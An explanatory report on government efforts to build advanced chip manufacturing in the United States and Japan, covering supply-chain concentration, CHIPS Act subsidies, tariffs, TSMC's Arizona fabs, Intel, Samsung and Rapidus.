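# Building advanced chip production in the United States, Europe, Japan and Australasia as an alternative to Taiwan and South Korea

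## How advanced chips are made and why so few places make them

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Modern designs have billions of transistors, which are switches that turn a current on and off. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large artificial intelligence models in data centres. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory that sits beside them. Since about 2020, governments in the United States, the European Union and Japan have spent heavily to build their own advanced chip production, and some proposals would include Australia and New Zealand. These efforts respond to the risk that supply could be interrupted, since Taiwan has earthquakes and China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

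Production of the newest kinds of chip is concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea. Japan is among the countries trying to gain advanced production, so the aim is not to move chips "out of Asia", as people sometimes describe it. Production of all kinds of chip taken together is fairly well spread. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, put China's share of the world's capacity in fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) at 24% in 2022, Taiwan's at 18%, South Korea's and Japan's at 17% each, the United States' at 10% and Europe's at 8%.

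The newest chips differ from the rest in their process node, the generation of technology used to make them. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer node, though the number no longer measures any feature of the chip. In 2026 the leading edge, the newest nodes in volume production, is about 3 nm and 2 nm. Chips from mature nodes, roughly 28 nm and above, go into cars, industrial machinery and weapons.

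### From design software to the data centre

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, is a fabless designer, meaning that it designs chips but owns no fab. It pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce them. Its engineers use electronic design automation software to turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of transistors and wires. Most of that software comes from two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and a US-based subsidiary of Germany's Siemens. Engineers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP, mainly from British and American firms. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, calculates that American companies took 93% of the revenue of the ten largest fabless designers in 2025, with Nvidia alone taking 57%.

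The layout has to suit one factory process, so a foundry gives its customers a process design kit (PDK), which contains the rules and models they need to design chips that will work when made with that process. A chip designed with the kit of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, needs substantial redesign before Samsung of South Korea can make it. Designers also finalise most chips one to three years in advance, according to Tung. A customer that loses its foundry therefore cannot just send its design files to another one.

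Chipmaking starts with the wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Suppliers grow a large silicon crystal, slice it into discs and clean them. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan lead this business, and GlobalWafers of Taiwan is another large supplier. Patel (2022) estimated in *I, Semiconductor* that more than 90% of raw wafers came from Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea.

In the fab, machines build up the chip in layers by repeating a cycle of steps. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. A developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. At some stages, another machine fires atoms of a different element into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Once the transistors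 are in place, more cycles add many levels of copper wiring, with a polishing step to keep each level flat. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in an earlier study for the same trade association, found that making chips takes as many as 300 different inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment.

The fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest layers, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines. These machines can't print chips without Japanese equipment and materials. According to Patel, Tokyo Electron had the whole market for the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it, and three Japanese firms made the resist. American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are strongest in deposition, etching and inspection. Companies from the United States, the EU and Japan together took 91% of the world's equipment revenue in 2022,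 according to Varadarajan and colleagues, so Taiwan and South Korea also depend on imported equipment.

A finished wafer holds many copies of the chip, each called a die. Probes test every die, and the share that works is the yield. Engineers develop a new process on a pilot line, a small production line where they find out what ruins dies before committing a whole fab to the process. TSMC makes nearly all AI processors. Tung describes AI chips as moving from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, and at 3 nm neither Samsung nor Intel, the largest American chipmaker, had caught up with TSMC as a foundry.

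The processor is a logic chip, which performs calculations. It needs memory chips to hold the data it works on, and for a large AI model that data must reach the processor extremely fast. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, right beside the processor, where thousands of short connections can run in parallel. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Each stack has a base die at the bottom. In newer products the base die is a logic chip, and TSMC makes some of these for the memory companies.

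Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory dies into one working unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), sets the dies side by side on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts this assembly on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. CoWoS has been scarce since 2023. Tung reproduces a forecast that the shortage will ease only slightly by 2027, although TSMC plans to expand its capacity by more than 60%. Some customers have turned to SPIL of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States or Intel. A fab abroad with no such packaging nearby has to send its wafers away to be packaged before they can be used for AI.

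At the data centre, the finished processors go into servers, which go into racks. One of Nvidia's racks holds 72 AI processors and 36 general-purpose ones. But an AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). Most of the others are simpler chips, such as power regulators and network components, and many of them are made on mature nodes. Chips make up over 95% of the rack's value.

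### How concentrated each step is

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each producer's percentage share. A single producer with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. If one country has 92% of production and another has 8%, the index is 8,464 + 64 = 8,528. At 80% and 20%, it is 6,400 + 400 = 6,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would produce the same score, about 1.2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If the twelve points lost by the largest producer went to a newcomer instead, leaving shares of 80%, 12% and 8%, the index would be only slightly lower, at 6,608, because the square of the largest share accounts for nearly all of the total.

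American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to everything that goes into AI and found that the markets most people argue about are the least concentrated, at 1,150 for the use of leading AI models and 1,410 for cloud computing. The chip-making steps all score higher. The table combines Akimitsu's values with newer market shares from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* and, for HBM, SamMobile (2026). Values marked "about" are the sum of the squared shares from those three sources, assuming that Micron holds the rest of the HBM market after SK Hynix and Samsung.

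| Step | Leading companies and shares | Date | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | top three, 74% | 2025 | 2,030 | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 2026 | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Foundry revenue, all nodes | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | April to June 2026 | about 5,350 | TrendForce |
| DRAM | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 25%, Micron 24%, CXMT (China) 10% | April to June 2026 | about 2,750 | Counterpoint Research |
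| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% | April to June 2026 | about 3,900 | SamMobile |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | 8,100 | Akimitsu |

The foundry row counts revenue, and leading-edge wafers cost far more than older ones, so TSMC's share of the money is larger than its share of the wafers. The row also leaves out the processors Intel makes for itself. The index in every row measures concentration by company, but a government worried about a blockade would want to know how concentrated production is by place. The difference is large in HBM, where Samsung and SK Hynix together give South Korean firms an 83% share. Counting the two as one producer raises the index from about 3,900 to about 7,200. Micron is an American company, but Tung describes Taiwan as a core base for its HBM production.

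The most quoted figure in this debate, that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, dates from April 2021. Varas and colleagues published it as a share of capacity at nodes below 10 nm, with South Korea holding the other 8%. Three years later, Varadarajan and colleagues put the 2022 split at 69% and 31% (a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of 5,722). The 23-point change looks too large to come from new construction alone in so short a time, and some of it probably comes from how the analysts counted. Akimitsu still gave 92% as a current figure in August 2026, citing a source from 2021.

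Since 2022 the leading edge has also spread beyond the two countries. TSMC has made 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm-class chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, and Intel makes its chip in Arizona. But TSMC has far more capacity. Tung cites a forecast that gave TSMC about 69% of the three companies' advanced capacity at the end of 2025, Samsung 21% and Intel 10%. The forecast counts everything from 16 nm down as advanced, which is a much looser definition than "below 10 nm". Comparing figures that use different definitions causes a good deal of confusion in this field.

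Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) expects the island to have 61% of world capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029, with 16% in the United States, 11% in South Korea, 7% in Japan, 4% in Ireland and 1% in China. A fair guess for Taiwan's share in 2026 is therefore 60–70%. ITRI's forecast gives a concentration index of about 4,160, half the 2021 figure. But ITRI assumed that every announced fab will open on schedule, and Tung himself notes that Intel and Samsung have already delayed some of theirs. Ownership also changes more slowly than location, since a TSMC fab in Arizona lowers the index by country but not by company. In the same forecast, TSMC holds 53% of 2 nm capacity, 69% of 3 nm and 85% of 4 to 6 nm.

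How dangerous a step is depends less on its index than on whether buyers can do without the supplier. Akimitsu distinguishes two ways a supplier can hurt buyers, by raising its price or by stopping deliveries. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ%. For a chemical that makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the price would make the chip cost only 0.1% more. But if the chemical's maker stops deliveries, the chip can't be made. A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or countries control that they can deny it to others. Most chokepoints in chip production are cheap but irreplaceable. Leading-edge fabrication is an exception because it is also expensive.

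### Why foundry production gathered in so few hands

Until the 1980s a company that designed chips normally made them too, as Intel still does. Taiwan's government acquired chipmaking technology in 1976 through a transfer deal with RCA, an American electronics company. It sent engineers to train at RCA and had its own research institute, ITRI, build a demonstration factory. In 1987 Morris Chang founded TSMC as a new kind of company, one that made other companies' chips and sold none of its own. Chip designers no longer needed their own factories, so firms like Nvidia could start with little more than engineers and software.

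Fixed costs then favoured large producers. A new leading-edge fab can cost more than $30 billion, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. If the owner writes off $30 billion over five years, that is $6 billion a year. At 50,000 wafers a month, the building and machines then add $10,000 to the cost of each wafer, or $20,000 if the fab runs half empty. So the foundry with the fullest order book has the lowest costs, and it can also afford the next fab. TSMC made a net profit of $15.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tung, so two such quarters would pay for a fab. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, made $0.3 billion. Patel argues that a fab making more than 100,000 wafers a month also gets more out of each machine than several small fabs with the same equipment, because it has more ways to balance the load between machines of different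 speeds.

Engineers also learn what goes wrong from each wafer they make, so the company that makes the most tends to reach good yields first, and good yields bring in more orders. TSMC made 11,878 different products for 522 customers in 2024, which gave its engineers a wide range of problems to learn from.

Customers' trust is harder to measure. A designer gives its foundry its most valuable secrets and then depends on it for years. TSMC has no chips of its own to favour, while Samsung and Intel both do, including some that compete with their customers' chips. Nobody can say how many orders they have lost because of this, but changes in market share since 2023 are consistent with some loss. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 60.1% in the first quarter of that year to 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 12.4% to 5.9%. Part of the gap arose because demand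 for AI chips raised the value of what TSMC was already selling. Even so, Samsung fell behind despite having plenty of capital, access to the same ASML machines and a 2 nm chip out before TSMC did, which suggests that money and equipment are not enough.

Taiwan's science parks also put fabs, packaging plants, chemical makers and repair crews close together. TSMC keeps nearly 7,000 research staff in Taiwan and starts each new node there, so the people who designed a process are nearby when problems arise. Foreign suppliers have set up there too. ASML opened a training centre for its EUV machines, and the American materials company Entegris is building a $500 million chemicals plant in Kaohsiung. Tung calls this system difficult to replicate. As a Taiwanese official he has an interest in saying so, but he also reports that American policymakers have come to agree that an isolated fab abroad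 costs more and is harder to coordinate.

### How the American and Japanese shares fell

According to Varadarajan and colleagues, the United States' share of the world's fab capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, and by 2022 the country made no logic chips below 10 nm. American capacity grew by 11% between 2012 and 2022, but the world's grew by 81%. From the 1980s, chip manufacturing moved first towards Japan, then to South Korea, which took over much of the memory business, and to Taiwan's foundries. Governments in the region helped pay for the fabs.

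Japan lost most of its share of chip sales but kept many factories. Its companies had about half of the world's chip sales in the late 1980s, largely because of memory chips, and about a tenth thirty years later. They mostly continued to design and make their own chips, and no Japanese foundry grew to rival TSMC. Japan still had 17% of world capacity in 2022, well above the American share, and was particularly strong in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In logic chips it had stopped advancing, and Varadarajan and colleagues describe it as building up production even at 10 to 22 nm "from a standing start".

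American companies, meanwhile, did very well without the factories, taking 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, or $425 billion. According to LaRocca, that was the highest American share since 1984. Most of the growth came from AI chips that American firms design and TSMC makes.

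## The United States: bringing established chipmakers onto home soil

The United States is trying to get companies that already make leading-edge chips to make more of them in the country, rather than founding a new national chipmaker. Since 2022 it has offered grants and tax credits to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and has threatened importers with tariffs. In August 2025 it became one of Intel's largest shareholders.

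Officials justify all this mainly on national security grounds. In a proclamation of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), President Trump said that the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. Missiles, radar, power grids and pacemakers depend on chips, and he wrote that an interruption to imports could "strain the United States' industrial and military capabilities".

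Working with established companies should also be quicker than starting a new company. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it up to volume. But a company that copies a process it already runs in Taiwan has finished the development before it starts building in Arizona.

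Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer, with Apple close behind, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Both companies are American, so a TSMC fab in Arizona can open with orders from long-standing customers.

### Grants, tax credits and a research centre

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on a chip factory and its equipment, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in July 2025. The Commerce Department negotiates each factory grant separately and pays it out as the company reaches milestones. Any company whose spending qualifies can claim the tax credit.

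The grants and the tax credit both lower the fixed cost of a fab. In the earlier example, a $30 billion fab added about $10,000 to the cost of each wafer. A 35% credit on the full amount would cut that by $3,500. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6 billion was about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona, so a grant on that scale would cut it by only about $1,000. The credit is probably the larger help, although the grants got most of the publicity. Neither reduces the higher running costs once the fab is open.

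To get the credit, a company must begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, less than four weeks before the deadline. Such a deadline gives companies a reason to start construction early, even if they have not decided when to buy the machines.

Part of the research money was meant for a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), where universities, start-ups and chipmakers could share equipment too expensive for most of them to own. The Biden administration chose a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run it. Natcast planned an EUV centre in Albany, New York, a design centre in California, and a pilot line with advanced packaging in Arizona. The Albany centre opened in July 2025. The next month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared Natcast's agreement with the government invalid and took back up to $7.4 billion. He argued that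 the Biden administration had no legal power to set up Natcast and had filled the company with its own people. Natcast then dismissed most of its staff.

The department kept the research budget and began offering money directly to companies, sometimes in return for shares. In December 2025 it proposed investing up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines. Losing Natcast leaves American researchers without the public pilot line that the Act's supporters had promised, and more dependent on what the companies choose to share. It doesn't delay the Arizona fabs, because TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan.

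### The government as Intel's shareholder

In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel $7.86 billion under the Act, and by August 2025 it had paid $2.2 billion. The Trump administration then used the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion meant for secure military chips, to buy 433 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9% of the company.

The deal changed Intel's incentives in two ways. The administration dropped the construction milestones, so Intel got the cash whether or not it finished the fabs on time. The government also took warrants to buy another 5% of the company at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. Some former directors had urged Intel to split off its factories, and the warrants make that more expensive for the other shareholders.

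Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that politics would increasingly drive Intel's decisions. Intel warned investors that the government's stake could hurt its business abroad, which brought in 76% of its revenue. Lutnick replied that the Biden administration had been giving the money away and that taxpayers would now get something for it. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

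The stake did well at first, and by January 2026 Intel's shares traded at more than double what the government had paid. But a higher share price doesn't bring Intel's fabs any orders. The critics' worry about politics is also harder to dismiss, because the same government sets tariffs and grants export licences for the companies that might become Intel's customers. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel shares a month after the government did, without committing to have Intel make its chips. It may have had good commercial reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a deal like that is about technology or about winning the government's goodwill.

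### Tariffs and the Taiwan deal

The 25% tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 covers very little. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, it applies only to logic chips within certain bands of performance and memory bandwidth, which covers AI chips but not laptops. Importers pay no tariff on chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies, consumer products or civil industry. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, this leaves chips not intended for use in the United States, such as those that pass through the country on their way to foreign buyers. A company filling a data centre in Texas pays no tariff wherever its chips come from, so the tariff gives it no reason to buy chips made in Arizona.

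The threat of a second tariff might change its mind. Trump's proclamation describes a later phase of "significant" tariffs on chips in general, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Lutnick repeated the offer in September, saying "if you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Officials were also considering tariffs on goods that contain chips, including laptops and servers.

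Such a tariff could be a powerful incentive because it applies to the value of the whole chip. Suppose an AI processor has a customs value of $20,000, including the $1,000 TSMC charges for the silicon. A 25% tariff would add $5,000, so the designer would save money by moving to an American fab even if the silicon cost several times as much there. For a cheap chip, where the silicon is most of the value, the same tariff would justify a cost difference of not much more than 25%.

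Technology companies object that a tariff takes effect at once but fabs take years to build, so for a long time the tariff would only make American data centres more expensive. Stan reports that in June the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimated that ending the exemption for data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. It also estimated that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members would pay much of the tariff, so they have a strong incentive to publish a large figure. The administration replies that it can phase the tariff in and exempt companies that invest.

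So far the administration has behaved as though the objection is sound. The Commerce Department was due to give Trump a review of the data-centre market by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. The broader chip tariffs still had not appeared on 26 November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. A day earlier the administration had proposed tariffs of 15% to 35% on many other imports, but Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports that chips from Taiwan and South Korea would be exempt. Companies therefore don't know the rate or scope of the chip tariff as they make decisions about fabs that will run for decades.

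The United States and Taiwan made a trade deal on 15 January 2026, a day after the proclamation. The United States agreed to a general tariff of 15% on Taiwanese goods. In return, according to Thompson Hine (2026), Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan also promised $250 billion in credit support for further investment. Lutnick was open about the leverage behind the deal, telling CNBC that "our president is the key to protecting their country" (quoted by Newsmax).

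The $250 billion included $165 billion that TSMC had already pledged to Arizona, according to Newsmax. When TSMC added $100 billion in July, its own pledges exceeded $250 billion. Taiwanese officials told Focus Taiwan that the memorandum set no deadline for the companies to spend the money.

The deal's import quotas would be a stronger incentive if the broad tariff took effect. A Taiwanese company building American fabs could import 2.5 times their planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times their capacity afterwards. For fabs designed to make 30,000 wafers a month, that means 75,000 duty-free wafers a month during construction. Once the fabs open, the company could import 45,000 duty-free and make the other 30,000 locally. A company could thus avoid the tariff by making 40% of its American customers' chips in the United States, which gives it a strong reason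 to build some fabs there but only a weak one to move all its production.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act. It planned to spend $12 billion and make 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm from 2024. In December 2022 it changed the process to 4 nm and added a second fab to make 3 nm chips from 2026, bringing the total planned investment to about $40 billion (TSMC, 2022). The following summer it postponed production at the first fab to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, about two years after TSMC started making 3 nm chips in Taiwan.

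The fab first became profitable in 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that its profit fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter to NT$41 million (a little over $1 million) in the third. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the first fab was contributing to the company's profits as its output grew.

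Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If all were phone processors, at around 500 good dies per wafer, they would take about 200,000 wafers a year, or 17,000 a month. The real figure must be lower because the total includes smaller chips for watches. But the fab is planned for about 30,000 wafers a month, so phones and other personal devices probably take a large part of its output. The most visible American fab is not mainly an AI chip factory, although it has also made Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors since October 2025.

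TSMC completed the structure of the second fab in 2025 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Before then, it has to install the equipment and raise yields, and customers have to test their designs on the new line. The production target slipped from 2026 to 2028, but TSMC brought it forward in January 2026 because American customers wanted the chips sooner.

| Arizona fab | Process | Stage | Volume production | Source |
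|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | producing | since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
| Second | 3 nm | building complete, equipment due from late 2026 | third quarter of 2027 | Chen; The Korea Times |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 (1.6 nm class) | under construction, equipment due from September 2027 | by the end of the decade | Chen; GeekRadar |
| Fourth | 2 nm class or newer | site preparation in July 2026 | – | Chen |
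| Fifth | 2 nm class or newer | ground broken on 4 December 2026 | no date announced | GeekRadar |

TSMC has also begun early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant. The rest of the $265 billion is still a plan. TSMC describes six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as under way or planned, and the additions of July 2026 as an "intent to build several more". The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts those additions as four more fabs, for a total of ten. Wei, however, told analysts there would be "four or more", and agreed that this figure included packaging plants.

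Wei said the schedule for building them "will depend on the market situation". TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, so $265 billion is more than four years of its total spending at that rate, and it is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. Even when Arizona is complete, TSMC expects only about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be there, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Working On Semiconductor Tariff Framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says*.

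At the groundbreaking in December, Trump gave the total as $365 billion, apparently counting the July pledge twice. The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* reports that TSMC corrected him the same day.

Trump credits his tariffs for the fabs, while The Straits Times credits Biden's CHIPS Act. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest $100 billion pledge to the trade deal with Taiwan. The timing of TSMC's pledges closely follows US politics. It raised its total to $40 billion four months after the CHIPS Act, to $65 billion with its grant in April 2024, to $165 billion as Trump threatened chip tariffs in March 2025, and to $265 billion six months after the trade deal.

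Wei instead cites demand from American customers. Both explanations are probably true. The AI boom explains why TSMC is building so many fabs, including those in Taiwan, but not why it would put so many in Arizona, where production costs more. Political pressure seems to matter in that choice. Some customers asking for American capacity may themselves be trying to avoid a future tariff.

### Intel and Samsung

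Intel has the most advanced chip production in the United States. In late 2025 its newest Arizona fab began volume production on 18A, its 2 nm-class process. Most of the output is Intel's own laptop processors. In January 2022 Intel also promised two fabs in Ohio for $20 billion, with production from 2025, but it has since postponed the first fab to 2030 or 2031.

Intel's bigger difficulty has been finding outside customers. Microsoft and Amazon agreed in 2024 to have it make chips on 18A, but its foundry business still lost $13.4 billion that year, and nearly all of that business's revenue came from other parts of Intel. In July 2025, a month before the government bought its stake, Intel told investors that it might stop developing 14A, the process after 18A, unless it won a significant outside customer. State ownership gives Intel more time, but it can't make up for TSMC's years of experience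 with other companies' designs.

Samsung had a similar problem in Texas. KXAN's *Samsung seeking property tax abatements for $17B plant in rural Taylor* reported that the company was looking for local tax relief in 2021 for a $17 billion fab near Austin. Samsung chose the town of Taylor and aimed to start production in 2024. It went ahead with construction but held back on equipment because it lacked customers. Its CHIPS grant shrank from a proposed $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion as it scaled back its plans. Although the subsidy had been on offer for years, Samsung set out to start production in 2026 only after Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips from Taylor, running to 2033.

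### Texas and the Terafab

TSMC is also considering Texas, where it applied in November 2026 for a limit on school property taxes for a possible $22.6 billion site in Brazos County. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, construction would start in 2027, and the first chips, at 2 nm or newer, would come in 2031. By then, TSMC's next full generation, A14, should have been in production for about three years. The application does not commit TSMC to build, or even to buy the land.

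TSMC told the state that the tax limit would be "determinative". This is doubtful because the limit is worth $354 million, or 1.6% of the planned investment, and, as Mencinger (2026) explains in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, applicants to the programme have to show that they are considering other sites. The state comptroller accepted TSMC's argument without auditing its projections. The federal tax credit could be worth more than twenty times as much if most of the spending qualified, but a project that starts in 2027 would miss the credit's deadline unless TSMC does enough early work in December to count as having begun.

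Elon Musk's companies are planning their own chip complex, the Terafab, one county away. Musk aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer, though he admits the schedule is very uncertain. TSMC, which has far more experience, expects its own Texas site to take about four years from the start of construction to the first chips. Its second Arizona fab will have taken nearly five years from announcement to volume production.

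The Terafab's best chance of keeping to that schedule may be to use another company's process. Intel has joined the project, and TSMC has discussed using part of the site. Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any fab it took part in, while Musk wants the Terafab to run its facilities independently. TSMC and the Terafab have announced no agreement. Tesla has cut its forecast for capital spending in 2026 from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, but has not said that this affects the Terafab.

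## Japan: a new national foundry alongside a TSMC plant

Like the United States, Japan is paying TSMC to build fabs on its territory, in Kumamoto on the southern island of Kyushu. It is also paying for an entirely new foundry, which the United States has not tried. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded the new foundry, Rapidus, in August 2022 to make 2 nm chips at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

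The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) treats the two projects as steps in one policy. METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), a briefing for its committee on next-generation chips, says Japan should first secure the factories it needs now, then develop mass production of the next generation, then research what comes after. *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026), from the electronics industry association JEITA, puts Kumamoto in the first step and Rapidus in the second. METI wants yearly sales of chips made in Japan to rise from about ¥5 trillion to ¥15 trillion (about $95 billion) in 2030 and ¥40 trillion in 2040.

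Rapidus has a harder job than the TSMC plant. Toyo Keizai's *｢国策半導体｣ラピダス､2ナノ量産までの道筋* described the task in 2023 as a jump from 40 nm, the newest logic process then running in Japan, straight to 2 nm.

### The case for Rapidus

Atsuyoshi Koike, the chief executive of Rapidus, argues that "one or two companies are nowhere near enough" to serve as the world's leading-edge foundries, according to a Reuters interview cited in Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Akira Minamikawa of the research firm Omdia expects TSMC to keep most of the market, but he sees plenty of customers in the remaining 20% whose orders are too small or too low a priority to get capacity from TSMC. Others may want a second source in case something happens to Taiwan.

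Rapidus hopes to attract these customers with speed. Large chipmakers process wafers one at a time for the most delicate steps, such as lithography, and in batches for others, such as cleaning and heating. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, so that a wafer doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill and engineers can correct a problem on the next wafer instead of the next batch. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* adds that the method produces more data per wafer and makes it easier to switch between small and large orders. But a machine that handles one wafer at a time usually processes fewer wafers than a batch machine. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, calls it an open question whether the economics will work at the volumes that leading-edge chips need.

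Rapidus would also give Japan's makers of chip equipment and materials a leading-edge customer at home. Its chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, used to run one of them, Tokyo Electron. These companies already sell to the big foundries, and Rapidus will be a small buyer for years. It could be more useful to them as a place to try out new machines and chemicals while it develops its process, work that TSMC does in Taiwan, than as a customer.

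### From IBM's transistor to a chip that sells

Rapidus licenses its 2 nm process from IBM. IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015, so nobody has yet mass-produced chips with this process. TSMC's Arizona fabs, by contrast, copy processes that already run in Taiwan. According to The Japan News' *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025), Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM's American facilities for training.

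In IBM's transistor, current flows through a stack of very thin silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate that switches the current on and off. To make the stack, machines deposit alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch away the silicon-germanium, and fill the gaps with insulator and metal. Too little etching leaves silicon-germanium between the sheets, and too much thins the sheets.

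Rapidus started building its plant in September 2023 and had its first working transistors on 10 July 2025, which is fast for a new company. Koike did not disclose how many chips on the first wafers worked, according to The Japan Times' *Rapidus reports 2-nanometer progress, moving Japan closer to semiconductor goals* (2025). A working transistor shows that the machines and basic manufacturing steps work, but a chip needs billions of working transistors.

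The usual next test is static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor. An SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Four hold the bit, and two let the rest of the chip read or change it. The transistors have to match closely, because if some switch on at the wrong voltage, the cell may lose its bit or fail to store a new one.

Engineers then repeat the cell across a large array. TSMC's 256-megabit test array has about 268 million cells and 1.6 billion transistors. If each transistor has a small, independent chance p of being faulty, the share of arrays with no faults is about e^(−pN), where N is the number of transistors. For half of the arrays to have no faults, only one transistor in 2.3 billion can be faulty, and for 90%, the limit is one in 15 billion. Real arrays can have a few more faults and still work because chipmakers add spare rows of cells.

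A product is even harder to make than a test array because it combines SRAM with many kinds of logic circuit, has to reach the promised speed without using too much power, and has to yield enough working dies for the foundry to cover its costs. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* gives the share of TSMC's 2 nm test arrays that worked as more than 50% in April 2023, more than 80% a year later and more than 90% in May 2025. TSMC began volume production at the end of 2025, 32 months after the first result.

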